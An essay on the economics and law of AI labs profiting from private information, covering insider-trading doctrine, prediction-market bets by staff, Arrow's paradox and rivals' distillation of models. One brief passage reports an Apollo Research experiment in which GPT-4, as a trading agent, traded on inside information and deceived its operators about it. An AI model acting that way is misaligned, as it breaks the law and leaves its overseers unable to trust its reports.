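And nobody knew for certain that the shares would fall. If a trader gave the 15% fall a one-in-three chance and otherwise expected no change, the expected fall would be 5%. The best attainable profit would then average $7.5 million per company, a ninth of what it would be if the fall were certain. The trader would lose money in the two cases out of three where the shares didn't fall.

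Advance notice of the product may have been worth very little in this case. The plug-ins were public from Friday, and anyone who foresaw Tuesday's reaction could have sold shares on Monday. Traders needed to predict how investors would respond, and Anthropic had no obvious advantage in doing that. A lab knows more than outsiders about what its model can do, but share prices depend on what investors come to believe about the model.

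### A fund that was right about AI and lost most of its money

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, came closer than any lab to testing whether insight into AI makes money in the markets. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay predicting rapid progress towards superintelligence and a huge expansion of chips, data centres and electricity supply. The next month he launched a hedge fund with the same name. According to *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026), the fund gained more than 1,000% in its first two years and held $45 billion in assets at its peak in early July 2026.

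Aschenbrenner published the central idea before the fund made its first trade. Anyone could read the essay and buy the same kinds of shares, and some people later watched the fund's quarterly filings to copy its choices. Publishing the idea did not destroy the return, most likely because many investors did not believe it. Hirshleifer allowed for this when he described markets in which people hold different beliefs and each thinks they are better informed. In such a market, a public forecast can still be profitable until enough people are convinced. Because the fund made its return on a public idea, its record is poor evidence for the value of secrecy.

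Then, in July 2026, the fund lost most of its value within weeks. Faber (2026) reported in *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses* that the fund lost money on both its investments in AI infrastructure and its short positions in software companies. Four of its largest holdings at the end of March, including the memory-chip maker Micron, had fallen by more than 35% in July, while shares it had bet against, such as Adobe, rose sharply. Betting that AI would damage software companies would have paid well in early February, but the same kind of bet lost money in July.

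Borrowing turned a bad month for Situational Awareness into a near collapse. Son reports that the fund had leverage of up to 400%. If a fund holds $4 of shares for every $1 of its investors' money, a 15% fall in the shares costs the investors 60%, and a 25% fall costs them everything. Lenders make margin calls, which are demands for more cash or collateral, before losses get that large, and a fund that cannot meet them has to sell at whatever price it can get. Situational Awareness sold its leveraged share positions at a discount to Citadel, a much larger investment firm, and the fund's assets fell to around $10 billion.

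A later letter to investors put the July loss at 67%, according to Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*. The letter also reported that the fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to the end of September, which implies that it had multiplied its investors' money more than fivefold in the first half of the year.

The events of July didn't show that Aschenbrenner was wrong about long-term demand for chips. In the corn example, the speculator knows the news will come out before trading ends, so the price has to move by then. Aschenbrenner had no such date, and his lenders could refuse to wait for the price to move. The fund has since stopped borrowing and suspended short selling.

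A lab would have an advantage over the fund because it can choose when to release a product that might move prices. It could also trade without borrowing, so that it could wait out a fall in prices. But then its profits would depend on how much of its own money it could set aside, and frontier labs have already promised most of their money to the companies that supply their computing power.

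## What insider trading law and theory allow a lab and its staff

Hirshleifer's idea that Whitney could have bought cotton land before announcing the gin sounds like insider trading. Whether US law prohibits this kind of trade depends mostly on who trades and whose information it is. A lab can probably bet legally against other companies' shares before launching a product, but an engineer at the lab who makes the same bet without permission may be committing fraud.

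### Should insiders be free to trade?

Henry Manne, a law professor, argued in *Insider Trading and the Stock Market* (1966) that companies should be able to let their staff trade on inside information. He argued that a salary is a poor reward for innovation because nobody knows what an employee will invent or what it will be worth. An employee who can buy shares before the company announces the invention earns more if the invention is more valuable. Manne added that this buying moves the price towards its correct level sooner, and that most of the people who sell to insiders would have sold anyway.

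One weakness of this scheme is that it rewards anyone who hears the news, including people who had no part in the invention. Insiders can profit from bad news by selling short, so a researcher could make money from a failed training run. Insiders also have a reason to delay announcements until they finish buying.

Other critics object that insider trading is unfair, because ordinary investors cannot get the same information no matter how hard they work. Economists worry more about liquidity, meaning how easily people can trade without moving the price. Dealers in Kyle's model protect themselves against informed traders at everyone else's expense. Investors who expect such losses should pay less for new shares, which makes raising money more expensive for companies. Utpal Bhattacharya and Hazem Daouk tested this in 2002 with data on the world's stock markets. They found that companies' cost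 of raising money from shareholders did not change when a country banned insider trading, but fell after the country first prosecuted someone for it. This evidence is only moderately strong, because countries may have made other reforms around the same time.

A third group of scholars treats inside information as the company's property. On this view, an employee who trades on it without permission takes something from the employer, much like one who borrows the company's truck for a private business. The company could also permit the trading, which would make Manne's scheme an ordinary form of pay.

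In 1978, Anthony Kronman extended the property argument to contracts in general. Suppose a mining company spends $3 million on surveys and finds ore worth $50 million under a farm worth $100,000. If the company had to tell the farmer before buying, the farmer could ask for nearly $50 million, and nobody would pay for surveys. Kronman concluded that people who search for information at a cost should have a right to stay silent about it. The argument doesn't cover knowledge that costs nothing to acquire, such as a homeowner's knowledge of termites in the walls.

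Kronman's main example was *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817). In February 1815, Hector Organ, a New Orleans merchant, learned that Britain and the United States had made peace. He bought 111 large barrels of tobacco from Laidlaw & Co. before the news spread. The price then rose by 30–50% because merchants could export again. The Supreme Court said Organ had no duty to share the news, but ordered a new trial on whether he had misled the seller, who had asked him if there was any news.

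The case fits Kronman's argument poorly, because Organ's news of the peace was foreknowledge in Hirshleifer's sense. The whole city was about to hear it, so society gained little from his learning it a few hours early. The case for rewarding a searcher is much stronger when he finds ore that might otherwise stay undiscovered. By the same reasoning, a lab has a stronger claim to keep quiet about a new training method than about next week's launch date.

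### What US law forbids

The US ban on insider trading rests mainly on Rule 10b-5, a general prohibition on fraud that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 1942. Manabat's *Artificial Insider* points out that the rule does not mention insider trading. The SEC and the courts derived the ban from duties that particular people owe to others.

Company insiders owe a duty to the company's shareholders. If they have important information that the public lacks, they must either disclose it before trading in the company's shares or not trade. Lawyers call this "disclose or abstain".

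Outsiders can break insider trading law by misappropriation, which means trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. The Supreme Court accepted this theory in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997). O'Hagan was a partner in a law firm whose client was planning a takeover, and he bought shares in the target. He owed no duty to the target's shareholders, but he had deceived his firm and its client.

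Traders have no general duty to share valuable knowledge with the other side of a trade. The Supreme Court held this in *Chiarella v. United States* (1980), overturning the conviction of a printer who had worked out the names of takeover targets from documents he was setting in type. It repeated the point in *Dirks v. SEC* (1983). Raymond Dirks, an analyst, had warned clients about a fraud at an insurance company after a former officer told him of it. The Court found him not liable because the officer wanted to expose the fraud and gained nothing personally from the tip.

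### The ore strike at Timmins

The best-known test of these duties is *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur Co.* (1968), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Texas Gulf, an American mining company, had surveyed more than 15,000 square miles of eastern Canada from the air. In November 1963 it drilled a first hole near Timmins, Ontario, and found copper and zinc along roughly 600 feet of core. None of the company's expert witnesses had heard of a comparable first hole.

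Texas Gulf did not yet own all the surrounding land. Its president told the exploration team to keep the result secret, even from other officers and directors. The team concealed the hole and deliberately drilled a barren one away from the ore. The company then bought land until 27 March 1964.

Meanwhile, several people who knew about the hole, and others they had tipped off, bought Texas Gulf shares. Before the discovery, this group owned 1,135 shares. By the end of March, it owned 8,235 shares and 12,300 calls, which are options to buy shares at a fixed price. In February, senior officers who knew of the discovery also accepted stock options from a committee that was unaware of it.

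On 11 April, New York newspapers reported a major ore strike. Texas Gulf replied the next day that its drilling "has not been conclusive", although the SEC's experts calculated that the company had already found at least 6.2 million tons of ore. On 16 April it announced 25 million tons. Shares that insiders had bought for about $18 in November were worth $58.25 by mid-May.

The court accepted the company's secrecy because the delay served a valuable business purpose and management could decide when to disclose, within the rules of the SEC and the stock exchanges. But it held that the insiders who bought shares while they knew the drilling results had broken the law. Even if the company had forbidden them to disclose the results, they should have stayed out of the market.

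The insiders also argued that a single drill hole does not prove there is a mine. The court answered that information can matter to investors well before it is certain, depending on how likely an event is and how large it would be. It treated the insiders' purchases as evidence that the drilling result mattered, since some of them had never bought calls before. One was a company lawyer who bought a call the day he helped prepare an offer for nearby land. The problem with Manne's scheme is that it would reward people like him, who had not found the ore. The judges rejected the incentive argument, calling such profits secret pay at the expense of uninformed investors, and noted that companies could reward staff with properly run stock options.

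Insiders must also wait for the news to spread before they trade. A director who phoned his broker just after the press conference on 16 April acted too soon, because the news did not reach the Dow Jones wire until 10:54, more than half an hour later.

Kronman's argument explains why the company could buy from the landowners but its staff could not buy from the people who sold shares. The company had paid for the search, and its employees were trying to collect a second reward from information that belonged to their employer. A principle of equal access to information does not explain the difference, because the landowners knew no more than the people who sold shares.

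The table applies each step to a lab that has an unreleased capability.

| Texas Gulf | A lab | Position under the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Geologists find rich ore | Researchers find that a model can do routine legal work | No duty to announce it at once |
| The company hides the result | The lab shows the test results only to a small team | Legal while secrecy serves a business purpose |
| The company buys land | The lab signs contracts for chips and data | Legal without telling the sellers why |
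| Senior officers accept stock options | Executives accept share awards | They must first tell whoever grants the awards |
| Staff buy company shares and tip friends | Staff buy the lab's shares and tip friends | Illegal until the news has spread |
| A press release plays down the rumours | The lab plays down rumours of a breakthrough | Illegal if it misleads investors; later rulings also require intent or recklessness |

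These rules cover private companies' shares too. In 2011 the SEC sued Stiefel Laboratories, a privately held maker of skin treatments, for buying back its employees' shares cheaply while hiding information about their real value. A lab that bought shares from its staff while concealing a breakthrough would risk a similar suit.

Texas Gulf needed secrecy for only four and a half months, because nobody could take the ore once the company owned the land. Unlike Texas Gulf, a lab cannot keep rivals from developing a capability it has announced, so it may have a business reason to stay silent until they catch up. Judge Moore, who dissented, worried about research departments in particular. A company that keeps promising results quiet is concealing information, but if it announces them and they come to nothing, critics will say it misled investors.

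### A lab trading on its own launch plans

Suppose a lab shorts Thomson Reuters shares just before releasing a tool for legal work. The lab is not an insider of Thomson Reuters and owes its shareholders no duty, and it cannot misappropriate its own plans. The trade is therefore legal under Rule 10b-5. This principle is well settled, although no court appears to have applied it to an AI lab. Some short sellers already work this way, researching a company, betting against it and then publishing what they found.

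The lab could still break the law by lying about the launch to move the price, or by using information that Thomson Reuters had given it in confidence as a customer. European Union law is stricter. It forbids anyone who knowingly holds inside information from trading on it, even if they owe no one a duty, so a lab's unannounced launch might count as inside information if it would clearly affect another company's shares.

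If a lab let an AI model do the trading, the model might use inside information and deceive its operators about it. Manabat describes an experiment by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which GPT-4 did both while acting as a trading agent. No US statute or SEC rule deals specifically with insider trading by AI. A lab would be wise to keep its customers' secrets away from any model that trades.

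Noise traders would lose as much to the lab as to an illegal insider with the same information, so the liquidity objection to insider trading applies to both trades. US courts, however, look for a breach of duty.

### An employee making the same trade

An employee who trades on a lab's launch plan is using someone else's information. The closest precedent is *SEC v. Panuwat*. Matthew Panuwat worked at Medivation, a cancer-drug company, and learned in August 2016 that Pfizer was about to buy it. Within minutes he bought call options on Incyte, a similar company that had no part in the deal. Incyte's shares rose by about 8% when the news came out, and Panuwat made roughly $107,000. A jury found him liable for insider trading in 2024.

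The SEC argued that Panuwat had misappropriated Medivation's information. The company's policy barred staff from using its confidential information to trade in other listed companies, and he had signed a confidentiality agreement. A lab employee who sold Thomson Reuters short before a secret launch would be in much the same position.

The law is settled that an employee can misappropriate an employer's information, but it is less clear how closely the employer must be connected to the company whose shares are traded. Panuwat could expect investors to look for the next takeover target among similar companies, whereas a lab's staff may have little idea which shares a new model will move. A one-in-three chance of a 15% fall in a share price would probably be material under the Texas Gulf test, but a vague sense that AI is bad for software companies would not.

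An employee who trades with the lab's permission is in a different position, because the Supreme Court said in *O'Hagan* that someone who tells the source of the information about a planned trade does not deceive that source. A lab might therefore be able to pay its researchers by letting them use its information to trade other companies' shares, which is close to what Manne proposed. Nobody seems to have tested this in court with an employer's launch plans.

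### Bets on prediction markets

Prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi let people bet on events, including the release dates of AI models. *Wired* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on such markets. According to the extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, the company did not name the employee or give details of the trades. Gizmodo reports that Unusual Whales, a financial data company, had flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, on events such as the release of GPT-5. Well-timed bets can be lucky, so these figures do not show how many employees were betting.

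The same month, Kalshi fined a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast $20,000 and suspended the editor for two years. The editor had traded about $4,000 on markets related to MrBeast's videos, Fortune (2026) reported. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates prediction markets, also issued an advisory on them that February. In an advisory, the agency explains to traders how it reads the law, but courts do not have to agree.

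On 27 May, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced criminal charges against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*. It accused him of betting on the company's list of the year's top searches before Google published it, risking about $2.75 million between October and December 2025 and making about $1.2 million. Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026), a law firm's analysis, recounts the allegation that he first bet on Kendrick Lamar as the most-searched person, then switched to the singer d4vd when Google's internal data changed. Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the case, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

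Employers can clearly dismiss staff for such bets, but it is less certain that the bets are crimes. Sidley identifies several open questions. The commodities fraud charge depends on whether the contracts are "swaps", a category that includes contracts on events with financial or economic consequences, but the top searches of the year mainly affect Google's own revenue. US commodities law also may not apply to Spagnuolo, who lives in Switzerland.

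The wire fraud charge raises a different problem, because prosecutors must show that the information was Google's property. In *United States v. Chastain* (2025), the Second Circuit overturned the conviction of a manager at OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, who had bought items before the site featured them. The court held that confidential information counts as property only if it has commercial value to the business.

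A case about an AI model's launch date would probably be easier to prosecute on both points, because launches can move the shares of whole industries, as in February 2026, and labs have obvious commercial reasons to control their timing.

In April 2026, prosecutors brought their first case of this kind, against Gannon Van Dyke, a soldier who had helped plan the US operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. They say he made more than $400,000 from 13 bets connected with the operation. Law360's *Soldier's Maduro Raid Betting Case Set For December Trial* reported that the judge had scheduled a trial for December. *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet* (Fisher, 2026) reported in October that the judge was still considering whether his betting was insider trading. The ruling may not settle how the law treats a lab's staff, because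 the soldier also faces a rule on confidential government information.

### A former employee running a fund

Under settled law, leaving a lab does not free a person to trade on its secrets. A confidentiality agreement usually outlasts the job, and a former researcher who knows about an unreleased model can misappropriate that information just as a current one can. Under the same law, a fund manager who gets tips from former colleagues may also be liable if the colleagues breach a duty for personal benefit and the manager knows it.

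But former employees may use their general skill and judgment. The Second Circuit said in the Texas Gulf case that even insiders need to share only the basic facts with other investors, not their expert analysis or educated guesses. Someone who has spent years training models may simply be better at predicting demand for chips. Aschenbrenner had at least published the central idea behind his fund.

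The boundary is hard to draw in AI research. Suppose a researcher learns at work that a certain method keeps improving as the lab adds computing power, then leaves and buys shares in chip makers. The belief that AI will need more chips is an ordinary forecast, but the experiment behind it may be a trade secret. Courts would have to decide how much the trade depended on the experiment, and whether the result was still secret and important when the researcher bought the shares. The case against the researcher weakens the longer they wait to trade.

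### Why these rules make a lab's secrets easier to keep

Hirshleifer's speculator wants the news to come out soon after he buys. Staff who could trade freely would have the same motive to leak a lab's plans, and even if they told nobody, rivals could notice a run of confident bets on a release date. The law removes much of the temptation to leak by punishing staff who trade for themselves. Staff can still earn from the secret through their pay and their shares in the lab, which are worth more if the lab keeps its lead.

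*Chastain* gives companies another reason to guard information. According to Sidley, the complaint against Spagnuolo emphasises how much Google spends on its annual search campaign and how carefully it protects the results. But heise online's *Insider Trading* reported that Google also said the material was in principle available to all its employees, which a defence lawyer could use to question how secret it was. A lab that wants prosecutors to protect its launch plans therefore has reason to restrict access and label documents confidential.

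Companies are also writing their own stricter rules. Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* reports that Anthropic was considering requiring all employees to sell their shares through plans fixed in advance once the company went public. Such plans would not stop an employee from betting on a model's release date, so some companies now ban all bets on their own business. OpenAI's ban covers only trades in which inside knowledge gives an unfair advantage.

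An employee who publishes a lab's secret without trading on it or gaining from it is not an insider trader, just as the officer who tipped off the analyst in Dirks v. SEC was not. To stop that employee, the lab has to rely on confidentiality agreements and trade secret law.

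## Selling the use of a model while keeping the method secret

Confidentiality agreements and trade secret law help a lab control what its staff disclose, but customers want to know what they are buying before they pay. Telling them more may leave the lab with less to sell.

### Arrow's paradox

Arrow described this difficulty for knowledge in general in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Suppose a chemist finds a cheaper way to make a dye and offers the recipe to a manufacturer for $1 million. The manufacturer can't tell whether the recipe is worth that much without reading it, but after reading it, the manufacturer no longer needs to buy it.

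Arrow thought buyers might offer the average value of similar information they had bought before. That would be too little for an outstanding recipe, so the chemists with the best recipes would have the most reason not to sell.

Even a buyer who pays for the recipe can end the chemist's monopoly by passing on copies at almost no cost. The chemist could keep the recipe secret and make the dye instead, but may not have a factory. Arrow pointed out that the owner of an idea may be worse at exploiting it than other people.

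Patents let a seller reveal knowledge and still charge for its use. But Arrow doubted that any law could protect knowledge completely. Companies reveal part of what they know by using it, and employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs. The boundary between one idea and the next is also hard to define. For example, if tests show that a metal resists heat, a rival can use that discovery by trying chemically related metals instead.

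### Selling a tip or selling shares in a fund

*Direct and Indirect Sale of Information* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 1990) compares two ways of selling private information about a stock. In a direct sale, the seller gives the information to subscribers, who trade on it. In an indirect sale, the seller runs a fund that trades on the information, and investors buy shares in the fund.

A direct seller cannot control how subscribers trade, and their trading moves the price. In the single-round version of Kyle's model, one insider made $250,000 on average. Ten traders with the same tip would make only about $144,000 in total, and a hundred would make about $50,000 in total. Each trader ignores how their buying harms the others, so together they buy more than a single insider would and push the price closer to the true value. Subscribers will not pay more for a tip than they expect to earn from it.

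Running a fund solves this problem because the seller decides how much to trade. But a fund that charges the same price for every share may capture less of its customers' gains than a newsletter would. Admati and Pfleiderer found that when a fund prices this way and traders are identical, the better choice depends on how much the market price reveals. If the fund can price more flexibly, such as by adding a joining fee, it always earns more than the newsletter. This result may change when traders have different information of their own and can buy several risky assets, because a subscriber can combine a tip with private knowledge and a fund manager cannot do that for them.

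A direct seller can protect the value of a tip by limiting the number of buyers or making the tip less precise. García and Sangiorgi's *Information Sales and Strategic Trading* (2011) finds that the best policy is always to sell either very precise information to a few traders or very vague information to as many as possible. Selling vague information widely is better when the benefit of spreading risk among many traders outweighs the loss from competition among them. Admati and Pfleiderer (1986) had earlier shown that a seller might add a different random error to each buyer's copy, so that the market price never reveals the whole secret.

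Companies that buy information to run their businesses can also reduce its value to one another. In *Information Sale and Competition*, Bimpikis, Crapis and Tahbaz-Salehi studied a seller of demand forecasts whose customers are rivals. If the customers compete by choosing how much to produce, a forecast of strong demand leads all of them to produce more, and the price falls. When competition is intense enough, the seller earns more by refusing some customers or making the forecast less accurate. If the customers compete on price, the same forecast leads them all to charge more, and each gains from the others having it too, so the seller earns the most by selling everyone the most accurate version.

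If a lab sold its model to several drug companies looking for the same compound, one of them might pay more for exclusive use than all of them together would pay for shared use. But a bank and a hospital that both use a model to write software do not compete with each other, so selling to one barely lowers the model's value to the other. Most of a general-purpose model's customers are probably in this position, which gives the lab good reason to sell widely.

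### How model access avoids the paradox

With paid access to a model, the lab keeps the method secret, runs the model on chips it controls and sells the answers, so the arrangement is more like the fund than the newsletter.

A law firm considering a model can try it on twenty old contracts and compare the answers with its lawyers' work. For a few dollars, the firm learns how well the model reads contracts but very little about how the lab trained it.

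Arrow's paradox still applies to each answer, since a customer can't know what it is worth before reading it. But each answer costs little, and a customer who has bought thousands can predict fairly well whether the next will be worth the money. Arrow's average-value rule therefore works much better for frequent small purchases than for a single million-dollar method.

To sell the use of a model, a lab must keep the method secret but show what the model can do. Law firms, for example, would not buy access to a model if the lab hid the model's skill with contracts.

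A model's customers can use the text they receive to train another model. This is an important difference from a fund, whose investors receive money, which reveals little about the manager's next trade.

### What the answers give away

Distillation starts with a large set of questions about the ability the copier wants, such as fixing software bugs. The copier sends them to the stronger model, saves the answers and discards the bad ones, perhaps by running each corrected program to check that it works. It then adjusts the weights of its own model until that model is likely to produce similar answers. Finally, the copier tests its model and writes more questions on the points where it is still weak.

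Answers that include the model's reasoning are especially useful to a copier because they show the steps as well as the result. The copier never obtains the original weights or training recipe, and it still needs a capable model to start from, but it can skip some of the experiments that the first lab paid for.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of together generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate technique that labs routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but it objected to copying a competitor's model in breach of the terms of service. Fortune (2026) reported a dispute over what counts as theft and what is standard industry practice.

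In September, Anthropic reported five campaigns aimed at distilling Claude, totaling nearly 200 million exchanges, according to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026). Anthropic attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. The increase since February may partly reflect better detection.

Ordinary prices are too low to deter copying. As a rough estimate, if each of those 151 million answers contained 2,000 tokens (the word fragments by which labs charge) and cost $25 per million tokens, the whole collection would cost about $7.5 million. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. The copier has other costs, including its own training runs, but the price of the answers is unrelated to what the lab spent on the work behind them. Like the buyer Arrow described, the copier can end the seller's monopoly, but it does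 so by buying answers in bulk rather than the method itself.

Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, sided with the labs in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named six companies and said distillation was the core of those companies' development strategy rather than a supplement to it. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of data taken from American models.

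The advisory is strong evidence of large-scale copying, but weaker evidence of how much the copying contributed to any one model. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although both were released after that period. It also reports that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development, which is what paying customers do with it. The number of exchanges does not show how many were used in training or how much they helped.

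### How labs limit the leak

Labs can hide the most useful part of a model's answer. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning and gave competitive advantage as one reason for withholding the full version. As a result, customers cannot check the steps. The advisory reports that copiers have found ways to extract reasoning anyway.

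Labs also close suspicious accounts and refuse customers in some countries. Copiers get around these controls through resellers known as "transfer stations", which forward requests and hide who sent them. If one route closes, software switches to another.

The agencies advise labs to alter their answers subtly when they suspect copying. This is close to Admati and Pfleiderer's idea of adding errors to what each buyer receives, although here the purpose is to spoil training data. If the lab suspects the wrong people, an honest customer who gets worse answers without knowing why may conclude that the model is poor and buy from a competitor. Copiers also test the quality of the answers to detect this defence.

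A lab can also restrict its strongest models to customers it trusts, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Only one of the misuse cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model, and that case was distillation. The advisory separately accuses Moonshot AI of using data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

None of this stops a copier from buying conversations other people have already had with a model. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers this route much harder to block than direct requests. The buyer needs no account with the lab, so the lab has no unusual activity to detect.

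### Patents, head starts and scarce inputs

Secrecy is only one of several ways that companies in most industries keep the returns from an innovation. In 1987, Richard Levin and colleagues published a survey of 650 American research managers, who rated each method of protection from 1 to 7. Secrecy scored 4.3 for new production processes but only 3.6 for new products, which a competitor can buy and take apart. A head start over competitors scored above 5 for both.

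Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh surveyed 1,478 industrial research labs in 1994, asking what share of their innovations each method had effectively protected. They published these averages in 2000.

| Method of protection | Products | Processes |
|---|---|---|
| Head start over competitors | 53% | 38% |
| Secrecy | 51% | 51% |
| Control of manufacturing | 46% | 43% |
| Control of sales and service | 43% | 31% |
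| Patents | 35% | 23% |

Both surveys covered manufacturing, so they aren't direct evidence about AI, but they do suggest why labs prefer to sell access. Selling access gives a product some of the protection that companies usually have only for processes. Customers can take apart a machine they buy, but when they send questions to a model, they see only its output.

Patents suit this business poorly. American patent applications become public after 18 months, and about half of them never lead to a patent, so an applicant can lose the secret without gaining a legal right (Boot and Vladimirov, 2024, *Disclosure, Patenting, and Trade Secrecy*). A rival could also use a patented training method inside its own data centre without anyone outside finding out.

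Disclosure can nevertheless raise profits. Boot and Vladimirov studied the American law that introduced the 18-month rule, before which an application became public only if the patent office granted it. Companies more affected by the change later cooperated more and charged higher markups. They suggest that companies can read each other's applications and avoid competing directly. The study measured cooperation indirectly, by counting how often companies discussed cooperation and competition in their annual filings. Some companies, mainly those with moderately good prospects of a breakthrough, moved towards secrecy instead. Disclosing to rivals may therefore not always cost a lab money, though the gain from avoiding competition comes partly at customers' expense.

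David Teece argued in 1986 that when rivals can copy an invention, the profits often go to whoever owns the "complementary assets", the other things needed to sell it. The British company EMI invented the CT scanner but left the business within about eight years of launching it. Competitors could figure out how the scanner worked, and hospitals needed training and maintenance that General Electric could better provide.

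Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj apply Teece's theory to AI in *Old Moats for New Models* and expect neither secrecy nor patents to keep competitors out for long. They still predict that a few companies will dominate, because rivals who know the method also need computing power, systems for serving customers, private training data and the information that users generate. They also list safety procedures and the development of performance tests. Google's search engine and Amazon's shop stayed ahead even though competitors understood the technology well.

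Labs do not own all these assets, and the owners charge for them. Peterson reports that 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came through the marketplaces of cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet. These companies took about 16% of those sales in fees. They also supply Anthropic with computing capacity and may develop competing models. A lab could therefore lose part of the return to its suppliers even if it keeps its method secret.

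### How long the secrets last

In the 1980s, Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American companies how quickly information reached their rivals. On average, rivals learned of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and of the details within about a year of its development.

Information about AI seems to spread faster. In *How useful is the information you get*, written in May 2026 for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck estimated that working inside a frontier lab is about as informative as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Staff Buck asked gave similar answers. The estimate is about information useful for AI safety, and Buck already hears a lot of industry gossip, so a rival trying to copy a product might value a lab's secrets quite differently.

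Some secrets have lasted longer. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. It kept the work behind o1 private for about ten months, although rumours of a project called Q* were circulating by November 2023. Buck thinks competition now forces labs to release models sooner, and a lab could wait longer again if it gained a secure lead.

Staff carry knowledge between labs, as Arrow expected. California, where most American frontier labs have their headquarters, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. A researcher who moves may not take documents or disclose trade secrets, but will still remember which approaches failed. Labs divide sensitive information among teams to limit how much each departing employee knows. Buck still believes that an ordinary technical employee knows more than half of what the chief executive knows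 and a well-informed outsider does not.

Another approach is to measure how far behind rivals' models are. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Buck warns that such gaps can understate how far followers trail in methods, because distillation improves a model without giving its developer the underlying techniques. In the Cournot example of a $1.2 billion capability, a seven-month lead would more than pay for the research.

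A lead quickly loses its commercial value. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) tracked weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between models by changing one line of text. The typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year. Newer models from other companies took about four-fifths of the lost share, and price competition accounted for almost none of the loss.

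These customers switch more easily than most. The whole market also grew about twelvefold during a typical model's first year, so a model could lose share without losing revenue. Models lost half their share of programming work in nine weeks and half their share of role-play in seven months, but their share of translation showed no decline.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated that the capability a developer carries from one model into the next loses 39–50% of its value a year, a far slower decline than that of any single model. The method therefore seems to be worth protecting for longer than the model it produced. This also helps explain why the 18-month delay before a patent application becomes public does little to reassure a lab, since a good part of what it knows would still be valuable to rivals by then.

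### What investors are paying for

A lab that sells access widely can still make money even if competitors gain on it every few months, but investors have paid prices that make sense only if labs earn much more. Funding rounds valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic at $965 billion in May. Peterson calculated how much revenue each company would need in ten years to justify these prices.

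The answer depends mainly on assumptions about the annual return that investors require and the cash margin, which is the share of revenue left after all costs, taxes and new investment. At a required return of 15%, a dollar received in ten years is worth 25 cents today, while at 10% it is worth 39 cents.

| Required revenue in year ten | 15% return, 25% cash margin | 10% return, 40% cash margin |
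|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1.32 trillion | $347 billion |
| Anthropic | $1.47 trillion | $386 billion |
| Both companies | $2.79 trillion | $733 billion |

OpenAI started with revenue at an annual rate of about $24 billion, which would have to grow by 49% a year for ten years in the demanding case, or 31% in the easier one. Anthropic started at about $47 billion and would need growth of 41% or 23% a year. If people and businesses worldwide were spending $5 trillion a year on AI software and services by the end of that decade, the two labs together would need to collect 56% of it in the demanding case, or 15% in the easier one.

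Valuations have since risen. OpenAI was seeking money in the autumn at a valuation of about $1.43 trillion, and some investors expected Anthropic's share offering to value it at $2 trillion. At those valuations, the combined requirement would be $5.37 trillion or $1.41 trillion.

In the demanding case, about three-quarters of the companies' value comes from cash they earn after year ten. OpenAI, for example, would generate $330 billion in cash in year ten. If that amount then grew by 2% a year forever, all the later cash would be worth $2.59 trillion in year ten, or about $640 billion today, which is 75% of the $852 billion valuation. No secret the labs hold today is likely to last that long. Investors who accept these prices must expect the labs to keep finding new advantages, or to control customers and computing power so firmly that rivals' knowledge hardly matters. Peterson also leaves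 open the possibility that these investors are wrong.

Subscriptions alone would not be enough. In one of Peterson's illustrations, OpenAI has 200 million paying consumers and 100 million business users, who together pay $52.8 billion a year. Even in the easier case, API customers would have to supply another $295 billion. This is possible, but the size of that sum explains why labs are looking for income beyond selling access.

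OpenAI's finance chief proposed licensing deals and payment by results in January 2026. An advertising pilot reached annualized revenue of more than $100 million in under six weeks. OpenAI also owns a stake in Thrive Holdings, whose businesses provide accounting and IT services, and a majority stake in a company that installs AI systems for customers. Services alone are unlikely to close the gap, because even Accenture, one of the largest consulting firms, generated only $10.9 billion in cash in its 2025 financial year, about 3% of what either lab would need each year in the demanding case.

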